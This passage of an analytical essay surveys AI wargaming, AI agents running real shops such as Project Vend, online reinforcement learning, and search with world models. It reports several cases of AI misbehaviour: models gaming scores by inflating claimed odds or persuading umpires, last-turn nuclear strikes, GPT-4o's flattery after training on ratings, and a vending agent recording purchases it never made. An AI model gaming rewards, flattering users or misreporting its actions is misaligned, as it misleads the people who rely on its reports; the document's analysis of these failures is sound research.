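Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to see similar escalation in their own games. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. In the first, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, though they held nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear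 weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's objective rather than from the models. Panda and Reddie blame the models' training text, which contains much more writing about threats and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version can't settle this. Their games also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

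They propose running one scenario a few hundred times on one fixed version of a model. The runs would vary in whether players are given a goal and whether they choose from a menu of actions or move freely. A few hundred runs should be enough to detect a large effect. For example, if players used nuclear weapons in 20% of games without a set goal and in 50% of games with one, about 36 games of each kind would usually reveal the difference.

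If the objective causes the escalation, rewarding a model for winning will tend to make it escalate, even if it starts out peaceful.

### How consistent are AI umpires?

Language models can also act as umpires, which removes much of the labour from a free game. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), by Hogan and Brennen, introduced Snow Globe, software that lets models or people fill any role, including umpire. The CIA's *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes an April 2025 game that paired six human players with AI agents.

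Epstein measured how much the umpire's method matters, using 378 actions from nine games with scripted players. For each action, the player stated the odds of success and listed points for and against. The action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus a bonus, reached a target number. Under the fixed rules,

target = (100 − stated chance in per cent) / 5 + 1,

rounded to a whole number, and the bonus was the number of points in favour minus the number against, up to 3 either way. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rules set a target of 9 and a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded with 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to use its own judgment, set a target of 12 and no bonus, and the same action failed.

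Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and asked two AI umpires to judge the same actions again. The table shows how often the outcome changed:

| Umpire | Allowed to adjust the rules' result | Free to set the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Free judgment therefore made both umpires much less consistent. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the results reached under the fixed rules, but the total number of successes rose by only 8 because the changes went in both directions.

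Inconsistency of this size would slow training but not prevent it. Suppose that an umpire's rulings differ from its usual view at random with probability f. Two rulings on the same action then disagree with probability

2f(1 − f).

For Opus 5's 15.9%, f is about 0.087. Random reversals multiply the difference in success between a better and a worse move by 1 − 2f, or about 0.83. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as many games. If the umpire could only adjust the rules' result, the developer would need about 6% more games.

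A consistent error is much worse, and Epstein's test could not detect one because it measured whether umpires agreed with themselves, not whether they were right. League and Dawson compare such an error to a butcher's thumb on a scale, where weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong weight.

### Should AI players replace people?

The main argument for AI wargames is repetition. According to Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, a human game is usually run once or twice with one group of players, whereas AI players can repeat a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions. League and Dawson add that researchers can control what AI players know and record their stated reasoning. Human players are hard to control because their backgrounds differ, their moods change from day to day, and a game encourages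 them to act when real leaders might wait.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Margo Cohen (2026) doubts that any of this will make models good players. She focuses mainly on matrix games, in which players propose any action and argue for why it should work. She thinks good designers use these games more to investigate how people decide than to see who wins. A model doesn't hold a grudge against another player, and it forgets different things than a person does. She also doubts that a model would keep a secret, or that it would value survival and stability as people do rather than simply pursue its assigned goal.

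Evidence supports some of these doubts. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame about NATO's defence of the Arctic, found that models playing Russia tended to act like a highly rational state. They could leave out the psychology of its leaders and the instability of its politics, even when the designers had given them a basic model of Russian priorities. League and Dawson found a different fault in a set of Napoleonic games. France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier, so the model seemed to be repeating history rather than responding to the game.

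But Cohen's strongest claim, that models may never run a matrix game as an expert does, goes beyond this evidence. Her objections also apply mostly to games that study people, while League and Dawson want to study decision-makers in general, including AI systems and people who take advice from them. A model that holds no grudges is a poor substitute for a general, but researchers can still use games to study how the model itself behaves.

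Matlin (2026), in *Position*, a paper with Mark Riedl, accepts this second use and rejects most others for now. It argues that wargames should currently test AI agents that might influence decisions. No wargame that includes language models should inform military plans or policy without a safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that the system is safe for that purpose. Matlin names five ways in which such games can fail, which could affect the accounting firm's game too:

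| Failure | How it might appear in the firm's game |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | The directors have already chosen the price cut, and present the AI game as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can find out why the umpire awarded the firm 400 customers |
| Role collapse | The model playing a rival begins to act like the firm's helpful adviser |
| Escalation through adjudication | The umpire turns a small price cut into a price war that no player chose |
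| Failure of strategic imagination | No player considers that the accountants might build their own software |

Human games can also have most of these faults. In Millennium Challenge, for example, human controllers scripted the victory. But when one model plays both sides and the umpire, the same blind spot can affect all three roles, and the game is unlikely to expose it.

### What would a model trained to win learn?

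Training an AI system in a military simulator is difficult in practice. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which describes a system that simulates small battles and suggests plans, found that reinforcement learning alone took prohibitively long. Combining it with imitation looked more promising.

With enough computing power, the model would learn whatever raised its score. Under Epstein's fixed rules, a player who claims a 60% chance of success needs to roll at least 9, while one who claims 95% needs to roll at least 2. The scripted players couldn't take advantage of this, but a trained model would soon claim 95% for everything. A free umpire might reject such claims, but the model would then learn to write arguments that convince the umpire, whether or not the plan would work.

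In Payne's simulation, two games ended with a winning nuclear strike on the last turn. Training on wins would make such strikes more common, because the simulation stops before the consequences occur. For the same reason, CEO-Bench rewarded agents for abandoning their customers near the end.

Developers could make these tricks less useful by changing the umpires, rules and final turn from game to game. A model might then learn habits that help under many different assumptions, such as keeping a reserve, hiding its intentions and checking whether its forecasts come true. But if all the designers were wrong about a fact, as the American navy was about Japan's torpedo, the model still wouldn't learn the truth from the games.

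A wargame provides one kind of feedback that no umpire can distort. Before each turn, a player can predict what the opponent will do, and the opponent's move shows whether the prediction was right. In Payne's games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, and Gemini's by 149. Developers could reward accurate forecasts as well as wins. But a model playing against AI opponents would learn to predict AI systems. To learn to predict people, it would need human opponents, and a six-turn game with three human teams produces only 18 moves in a day.

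## Can AI agents learn strategy from real work?

An AI agent that runs a shop or advises a company deals with real customers and rivals, and no umpire or simulator decides how they respond. Developers could record what such agents do and what happens afterwards, then train AI systems on the records. However, many outcomes would take as long to appear as they do when people make the decisions.

### From a decision to a lesson

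Suppose the accounting firm lets an AI agent handle renewals. Learning from this work takes five steps:

1. The agent decides whether to offer a customer a discount.
2. Software records what the agent knew, what it did, and how likely it was to do something else.
3. Months later, the software matches the decision to an outcome, such as whether the customer renewed.
4. A person or a training program estimates how much the decision contributed to that outcome.
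5. The estimate changes how the agent behaves, and the cycle starts again.

The last step can happen in several ways. Developers can update the model's parameters (weights) by reinforcement learning. The agent can write a note, such as "farmers renew without a discount", and read it before the next decision. Or a developer can fix a fault, for example by requiring approval for every discount.

Updating the weights can improve a skill that the model uses everywhere, but it usually takes many examples. A note can preserve a lesson from a single case, but it helps only if the agent finds it and acts on it. When a developer fixes the fault, it is the developer who has learned. Switching to a better model could also raise the firm's profits, even if nobody had learned anything from the renewals.

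### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people is unlikely to make AI systems superhuman in many important fields. They expect agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of in short episodes. Such an agent could take steps that set it back at first but lead to better results later.

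Silver and Sutton also want scores to come from "grounded" rewards, which measure a plan's consequences, such as profits or exam results. An expert who grades a plan before anyone tries it will mark down good strategies that the expert doesn't appreciate. People can still provide grounded rewards. For example, someone can eat a cake and report whether it was tasty, but a cook's judgment of the recipe in advance wouldn't count.

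Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, but a proof checker responds quickly and is always right. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents trained in simulators did not progress to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards.

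For such problems, they suggest learning the reward too. A neural network would combine measurable signals into one score according to the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would gradually correct the network. For the accounting firm, a very simple version might be

reward = w₁ × new customers − w₂ × cancellations + w₃ × change in cash,

where the directors' feedback adjusts the three values of w. The agent could then learn every day, while the directors gave their opinion only occasionally.

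This shortens the feedback horizon only if the quick signals predict the slow result. If a price cut wins customers now but starts a price war next year, the directors will have to correct the formula using one late, ambiguous outcome, which is the problem the formula was meant to avoid. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world delays will remain, since a new drug needs trials however well an AI system designs it. They say such delays may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself.

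### Do AI systems need data on long-term outcomes?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo debated this with Paul Christiano in 2021, in the comments under Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. They were mainly discussing what goals AI systems would acquire, but the answer depended partly on what data developers could train them on.

Ngo thought it would be very difficult to train AI systems by trial and error on real tasks with long feedback loops. He expected developers to teach systems to reason on tasks with quick feedback, and the systems to apply that reasoning to tasks with slower feedback. He argued that people do much the same, achieving most things through deliberate design and trial and error over days or weeks, because a year of trial and error teaches them little.

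Christiano summarised Ngo as claiming that outcomes over usefully long periods would be far too expensive to train on, and called this claim "close to 50/50". He expected companies to try hard to get such data, because short versions of many tasks are worthless. For example, hardly anyone needs a system that maximises profit over 100 minutes, except in fields such as day trading, where market prices immediately show what each position is worth. He thought collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was quite realistic.

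Christiano also thought a little long-term data might be enough. If training works for time horizons from one second to one month, it already covers more than six powers of ten, and extending it to two years adds only about one more. A system that has learned to combine hours into days and days into weeks might similarly combine months into years. He expected a model trained to predict one day ahead to do badly at 100 days, then improve greatly with a moderate amount of extra training.

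Ngo objected that the longer version of a task is often a different task. Increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, but over a year it might mean doing new research. He later found it plausible that long-term data would play a significant role, though he thought an agent would already need stable motivations to reach such distant rewards.

They also disagreed about the cost of feedback. Ngo distinguished feedback cheap enough for training from feedback used to judge a system already in use. Another commenter suggested that the second kind could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per case, since developers need it only once. Christiano expected a much smaller difference.

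A collection of ten thousand historical plans would probably be more useful for teaching a model to forecast how plans turn out than for showing which decisions made them succeed. About 3,120 trials are enough to tell a 55% success rate from a 50% one, but that figure applies to trials comparing two strategies assigned at random. Historical plans come from different markets and from managers who had reasons for their choices.

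### Project Vend

The best-documented attempt to let an AI agent run a real business began in 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices and answered customers' messages. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long to process at once.

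Claudius lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claudius received prompt, correct feedback and could record it, but still did not reliably learn from its mistakes.

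The second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on that phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the shop expanded to New York and London. But several things had changed:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| Purchase costs | Easy to overlook | Always visible in the stock list |
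| Requests for new products | Claudius quoted a price at once | Claudius had to research price and delivery first |
| Management | Claudius alone | A second agent as chief executive |
| Customers | Constantly pressed for discounts | Had begun to tire of doing so |

Anthropic did not train a model to be a shopkeeper, so its weights contained no lessons from the shop. Staff studied the first phase and rewrote the instructions, so people did much of the learning. They considered requiring the agent to do research one of the most effective changes. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the changes overlapped and the customers were changing too.

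A simple measure of performance can be misleading. A training program that rewarded fewer discounts would have counted the agent that served as chief executive as a success. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the chief executive also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

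Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that their machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. The agent's results with employees who had grown bored of tricking it were therefore a poor guide to how it would handle determined strangers.

### A shop and a café

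Andon Labs later opened larger businesses. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff and predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. When the shop had taken in only about $2,000, co-founder Axel Backlund said that Luna could do all the separate tasks but might lack "a strategic element", according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported in September 2026 that the shop was losing money.

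Luna also had trouble with memory, and a written lesson is of little use if the agent doesn't consult it when it's relevant. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it had written. People reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

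An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

Lukas Petersson, the other founder, is much more positive about vending machines, and told Fortune in June that he doubted people could do much better than the AI agents. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives no profit figures to support this, but describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to an agent called Vendo. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the event. An agent trained on its own notes would learn from false records like these, so developers would need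 independent logs.

Neither Luna nor Mona has yet provided evidence that an agent can learn from experience to run a business profitably. These are weak tests, though, because many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers, and no human is running an identical business for comparison.

### Training on users' reactions

Some companies do update a model's weights from real use, where the feedback is quick. The maker of Cursor, a coding tool that suggests edits as a programmer types, described its method in *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025). In a simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, while showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

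0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to show a suggestion only when p is above one quarter. The company could release a new version and collect enough data for the next update in about two hours. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them.

In this case, the model itself improved by learning from its work. But it learned when to interrupt a programmer, a decision that can be scored in seconds. An accepted edit would be rewarded as a success even if it caused a fault months later.

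Training on users' quick reactions can also give a model bad habits. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using new training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later judged that the changes had weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The accounting firm's directors might similarly rate an adviser highly for praising their price cut, long before they knew whether the cut had worked.

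### Rapid progress on freelance projects

AI agents have improved quickly at real paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on projects that freelancers had completed for clients, and measures how often judges consider the agent's result at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

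These figures compare different models, so they don't show an agent getting better at freelancing through practice. The projects also end with a finished product that a judge can inspect straight away. An agent could make an excellent advertisement for the accounting software and get full marks, even if the firm should have spent the money on support. The index measures how well an agent carries out work that somebody else has chosen.

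### What could thousands of deployments teach?

One director sees only a handful of market entries, but an AI company might have the same model advising thousands of firms. A lesson from one firm could reach all the others in the model's next update. Many deployments would provide more outcomes to learn from, but each outcome would still take just as long to arrive.

The adviser could also run experiments that no single director could, which would help where records of past decisions mislead. Suppose an agent offers discounts mostly to customers who seem about to leave, and 60% of them renew, compared with 80% of customers who got no discount. Discounts appear to lower renewals by 20 points. But if only 40% of the customers at risk would have renewed without one, discounts actually raised their renewals by 20 points. The apparent effect is the sum of the real effect and the difference that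 existed beforehand:

(60 − 40) + (40 − 80) = −20.

If the agent instead decided at random which of these customers got a discount, the two groups would be alike on average and a simple comparison would give the right answer. The same method could compare whole strategies across 3,120 firms in a year, as long as the firms didn't compete for the same customers. A recession would affect both groups, so it would distort the comparison much less than either group's results alone. But the strategy that did better in a recession might not do better in normal times.

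Petersson recommends that large companies let an AI agent run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one. This would be safer than an experiment, but customers would respond only to what the real company did, so the agent would have no outcomes of its own decisions to learn from. The company could still check the agent's forecasts.

Privacy limits how much firms can share. The records would include customers' messages and the accounting firm's confidential plans. If a rival used the same adviser, an update to the adviser trained on these records might help the rival predict the firm's prices. Firms worried about this would keep their data out of the shared training, and they would probably most want to protect their most strategic decisions.

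Experiments also create liability. A developer that assigned strategies at random would be giving some clients advice it suspected was worse, and a client that lost its business might sue. Companies will therefore want people to stop the agents' worst mistakes. In Project Vend, the agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Correcting the agents was quicker and safer than letting them learn from a legal penalty, and it worked because the employee knew the answer. But nobody at the accounting firm knows whether a 30% price cut is right, so if a cautious director blocks the cut, neither the agent nor the director will find out.

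### When the lesson arrives after the next model

Project Vend went through three models in about nine months. If Claudius had made a decision whose result took a year to appear, a different model would have been running the shop by then. At the current rate of progress measured by METR, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so the newer model might not make the same mistakes.

Old records are also hard to use for reinforcement learning. Developers can correct for a change of model by giving each recorded episode the weight

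Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where the two policies are those of the new and old models, and Π means that the ratios for all the decisions are multiplied together. If the new model is 10% less likely to make each of 50 recorded decisions, the weight is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The episode then counts for about one two-hundredth as much as a new one. A few other episodes may get enormous weights, which makes the result depend heavily on luck.

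Information in the records about other people stays useful longer. If a rival matched the accounting firm's price cut within a week, that is worth knowing whichever model proposed the cut, at least until the rival gets new managers. A later model could learn it from the firm's files, either in training or by reading them before giving advice.

For now, a company that wants a better agent next year has good reason to wait for a better model, since new models produced the gains on freelance projects and contributed to those in Project Vend. Training on a company's own long-term results would become more attractive if models improved more slowly, because records of those results would no longer go out of date before anyone could use them.

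## Can search and world models replace trained strategic skill?

An AI system might not need to learn strategy from outcomes if it could use a world model to predict what its actions would lead to. It could then search, comparing thousands of possible sequences of actions by their predicted results, and carry out the best one. A few records of how the accounting firm's rivals responded to price changes could improve the model's predictions of what the rivals will do next, even though those records can't show which strategy is best.

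### How tree search works

Many game programs look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which gradually builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, each search has four steps:

1. Select: the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
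2. Expand: it adds this position to the tree.
3. Evaluate: as in AlphaZero, a neural network gives each possible next move a probability and the position a value.
4. Back up: the program includes this value in the average for every move on the path it followed.

To select moves, the chess program described by Braun (2026) in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gives each move the score

Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

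and follows the move with the highest one. Q is the average value found after the move so far, and P is the probability that the network gave it. N is the number of searches from the position so far (counted as 1 at the start), and n is how many of them tried this move. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network likes but the search has hardly tried.

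Suppose a program can either capture a pawn or defend its king. The network gives these moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, and Q starts at zero for both.

| Search | Score for capturing | Score for defending | Move tried | Value found | New average for that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Capture | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | Capture | −0.8 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | Defend | 0.2 | 0.20 |
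| 4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | Defend | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Defend | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.54 | Defend | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The capture looks good at first, but the second search goes one move deeper and finds a dangerous reply. After six searches, the program has tried defending four times and capturing twice, so it defends. The score for capturing rises while the program searches other moves, so it will eventually check the capture again.

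### How strong are game programs without search?

Braun's program learned chess by self-play in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its rating depended heavily on how much it searched:

| Searches per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first 100 searches added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137. Search added even more for AlphaGo Zero, which was rated 5,185 with it and 3,055 without it. According to the Elo formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. It was still almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion.

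These programs combine search with trained skill, so they don't show that search can replace that skill. The network guides the search, and AlphaZero's training loop then trains the network to imitate the search. After training on enough examples produced by search, a network can play well with little search of its own. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes chess networks that play at up to human master level with almost no search, after learning to imitate a stronger but slower program.

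### How MuZero learned its own model

AlphaGo Zero could look ahead because its programmers had given it the rules of Go. DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had to learn a model of each game. It has three parts:

- A representation function turns the current position into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
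- A dynamics function takes the hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- A prediction function uses a hidden state to estimate which moves are good and how the game will end.

During training, MuZero started from a position in a game it had already played and predicted five moves ahead. Training adjusted all three functions together to bring the predictions closer to the actual rewards and results, and to the moves that search had preferred. The hidden state didn't have to describe the board, so it could leave out anything that didn't affect the result.

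MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. In Go, its model worked as well as the real rules even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. MuZero also set new records across 57 Atari video games, but search helped much less in those games, and the gains levelled off at about 100 searches per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought this might be due to a less accurate model.

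A learned model still needs a lot of real experience. A version of MuZero designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames for each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The games also gave it accurate scores. The accounting firm's rivals may change their prices only a few times a year, which would give a model far less data to learn from.

### What does search need in a real market?

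Search needs a list of actions worth considering, a world model, and a value function for unfinished plans. In chess, the rules provide the list of actions and the world model, and millions of finished games are enough to train the value function.

The firm's list of actions has no natural limit. Even with only ten options a month, there would be 10³⁶ possible three-year plans. A language model can narrow these down by suggesting actions other companies have tried, but search can't then choose an option the model didn't suggest. The depth of the search matters too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, notes that looking a short way ahead takes little compute but misses later consequences, while the number of possible futures grows exponentially with depth.

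A better world model can partly make up for a poor value function, and vice versa. If the firm's planner simulates all three years, it can use the final bank balance as the score, but the world model has to stay accurate for that long. If the planner simulates only three months, prediction is easier, but it needs a value function to judge whether 500 new customers are worth half the firm's cash and an angry rival, which is most of the original strategic question.

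### Why do the best-looking plans disappoint?

Small errors in a world model can compound. Suppose the firm's customer base would grow by 2% a month, but the model predicts 4%. After one month, the forecast is only about 2% too high. After 36 months, the forecast is 4.1 times the starting number of customers, while the true figure is 2.0 times.

The errors at different steps also need not be independent, because a wrong prediction can influence the decisions that follow (*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, 2026). If the model wrongly predicts that a rival will ignore the price cut, every later step of the plan will be based on that mistake.

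Replanning as events unfold limits the damage, but it can't undo a mistaken first step, such as a price cut that starts a price war.

Another problem, known as the optimiser's curse, is that a planner tends to overestimate the plan it chooses, because it picks the one with the highest predicted value. The overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans. Suppose every plan would really earn $100,000, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of $50,000. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will have a predicted profit of about $177,000, and the best-looking of 1,000 about $262,000, but both will earn $100,000.

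Search still helps if some plans really are better than others. If the true values vary with standard deviation τ and the errors with standard deviation σ, then the share of a plan's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This assumes that both follow a normal distribution. If τ and σ are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real, so the plan that looks best out of 1,000 will still be much better than an average plan. Long plans often have larger errors, so a smaller share of their apparent advantage is real.

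### World models written as code

Language models can now write a world model as a computer program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's written rules and records of five matches. The model wrote a program to simulate the game, and automatic tests compared the simulation with the records. When a test failed, the model corrected its code. An ordinary tree search then used the program to choose moves, usually judging a new position by playing random moves from there to the end of the game.

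This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice of moves in nine of ten games, including most of the four that the researchers invented. This is fairly good evidence that search with little trained judgment can beat a language model's direct choices when someone can write down the rules, though current models would be stronger opponents. Gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, was too difficult to simulate accurately. After 500 attempts to correct the code, the program still got more than a fifth of the test transitions wrong.

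A world model can also pass every test and still lead an agent to plan badly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested simulations of a small war game that left out one rule, a tiebreak based on the pieces each side had left. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of games between players who moved at random, but about half of games between competent players. A simulation without it could pass all its tests on random games and be right about at least 98% of the positions the search visited. An agent that planned with such a simulation won only 40.4% of games, counting draws as half, compared with 49.5% for an agent that planned with the full rules.

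The expected harm from such an omission is

c(1 − r)ᴺ,

where c is the cost of not knowing the rule, r is the share of random games in which it matters, and N is the number of games checked. With r at 2.5%, 20 random games would miss the rule 60% of the time, and 200 games would almost always reveal it. If the rule mattered in only one random game in 10,000, 200 games would miss it 98% of the time.

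Adding examples to the instructions did not fix the simulation. The language models that Aguilar Martín tested could turn written rules into code, but didn't work out the missing rule from examples of play. In another small game, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with one played by a reliable planner revealed a fault. The accounting firm has no reliable planner to show which situations matter, and no rulebook describing how its rivals set prices.

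### Can language models imagine the results?

A language model can also predict outcomes in words, without writing a program. But *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several studies that found language models unreliable as simulators. Accurate predictions improved agents' decisions, and inaccurate ones made them worse. For learned world models, total error was only weakly related to how well they worked for planning. Errors in the facts that affected the decision mattered much more. A model of the accounting firm's market could therefore be wrong about many things and still be useful for planning, provided it predicted the rivals' response correctly.

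Language models don't always use good predictions well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a copy of their environment where they could try an action before taking it. In tasks such as pushing boxes and moving through rooms, the copy showed exactly what would happen. Most models did slightly worse on average with this tool than without it, although the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some agents hardly ever used it, and others misread the results. A conventional search program avoids part of this problem because its code determines when to simulate and how to compare the results.

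In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how language models look ahead by themselves. They had models play the board game four-in-a-row and mapped the tree of moves each model considered in its written reasoning. On average, the models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research put the figure for people at 4 to 6. The models' choices were also easier to predict by ignoring everything in the tree after the first move than by using the whole tree. When only one of these two methods predicted a choice correctly, it was the first-move method 1,236 times and the whole-tree method 512 times.

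Chen and colleagues could analyse only models whose full reasoning is visible, which excluded the leading commercial ones. All the models that Qian's and Chen's groups tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, GPT-6 Astra planned its moves from rules it had inferred itself.

### Teaching a model to imitate search

Developers can also use search to produce training material. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained programs similar to MuZero on four board games. They turned the programs' searches into written reasoning that gave the chosen move, an alternative and the opponent's likely reply. A language model then practised choosing moves. A frozen copy of the model, which was also given the written reasoning, assigned probabilities to each possible next word, and training moved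 the learning model's probabilities toward those of the copy.

To see whether search itself mattered, Molfetta and colleagues trained other copies the same way on material from a simple program with fixed rules. They tested all the models on 15 new games and six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Games won: before / simple program / search | Mathematics score: before / simple program / search |
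|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% / 35% / 45% | 24.1 / 33.9 / 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 45% / 45% / 55% | 48.3 / 51.0 / 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 54% / 56% / 63% | 74.9 / 74.9 / 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% / 50% / 50% | 19.5 / 19.3 / 19.2 |

For the first model, material from the simple program produced two thirds of the improvement in games and more than three quarters of the improvement in mathematics. Material from search added some improvement in games for three of the four models, but very little in mathematics except for the first model. This is modest evidence that a model can absorb some of the judgment that search produces.

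### Does search only move the missing ground truth?

Lehrach and colleagues had this problem even in games. They had the language model write value functions, but could not correct them the way they had corrected the rules, because there was "no ground truth to compare to". So they had it write several and kept the one that did best in a tournament. The firm's planner could also write many value functions for unfinished business plans, but it would have no quick tournament for choosing among them.

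For long strategies, search mostly shifts the problem of missing ground truth to the value function or the later steps of the world model. But a world model makes better use of the available evidence. Reinforcement learning on a company's three-year plan might produce a single score, while a world model can learn from every week's sales and every change in a rival's price. It can also learn from competition between other companies.

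Real tests can correct the predictions that matter most. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model predicts which proposed AI experiments will work. Researchers run a few of the highest-rated ones and add the results to the records the model uses for its next predictions. This counters the optimiser's curse, in which the highest-rated proposals are the most likely to be overrated. The firm could similarly try its best-looking price cut in one region. The test would show within months how customers respond, but it would not show whether a rival would tolerate the same cut nationwide for three years.

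Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, propose much larger models of whole economies. They point out that an economy, unlike the motion of a planet, depends on what people expect. For example, a bank may fail because depositors expect it to and withdraw their money. An economic world model would therefore track each household's and firm's beliefs and finances, as well as prices and laws. At each step, the simulated people and firms update their beliefs and act, and their combined actions produce the next prices.

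An AI agent could test a plan in such a model before trying it in the real economy. But Han and colleagues' survey found that most existing systems are at the lower levels of the survey's six-level scale, and that few are continually checked against real data. A model of the accounting firm's market would also need to represent the rivals' beliefs about the firm's cash, and the firm can't observe those beliefs.

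### How well can AI systems forecast?

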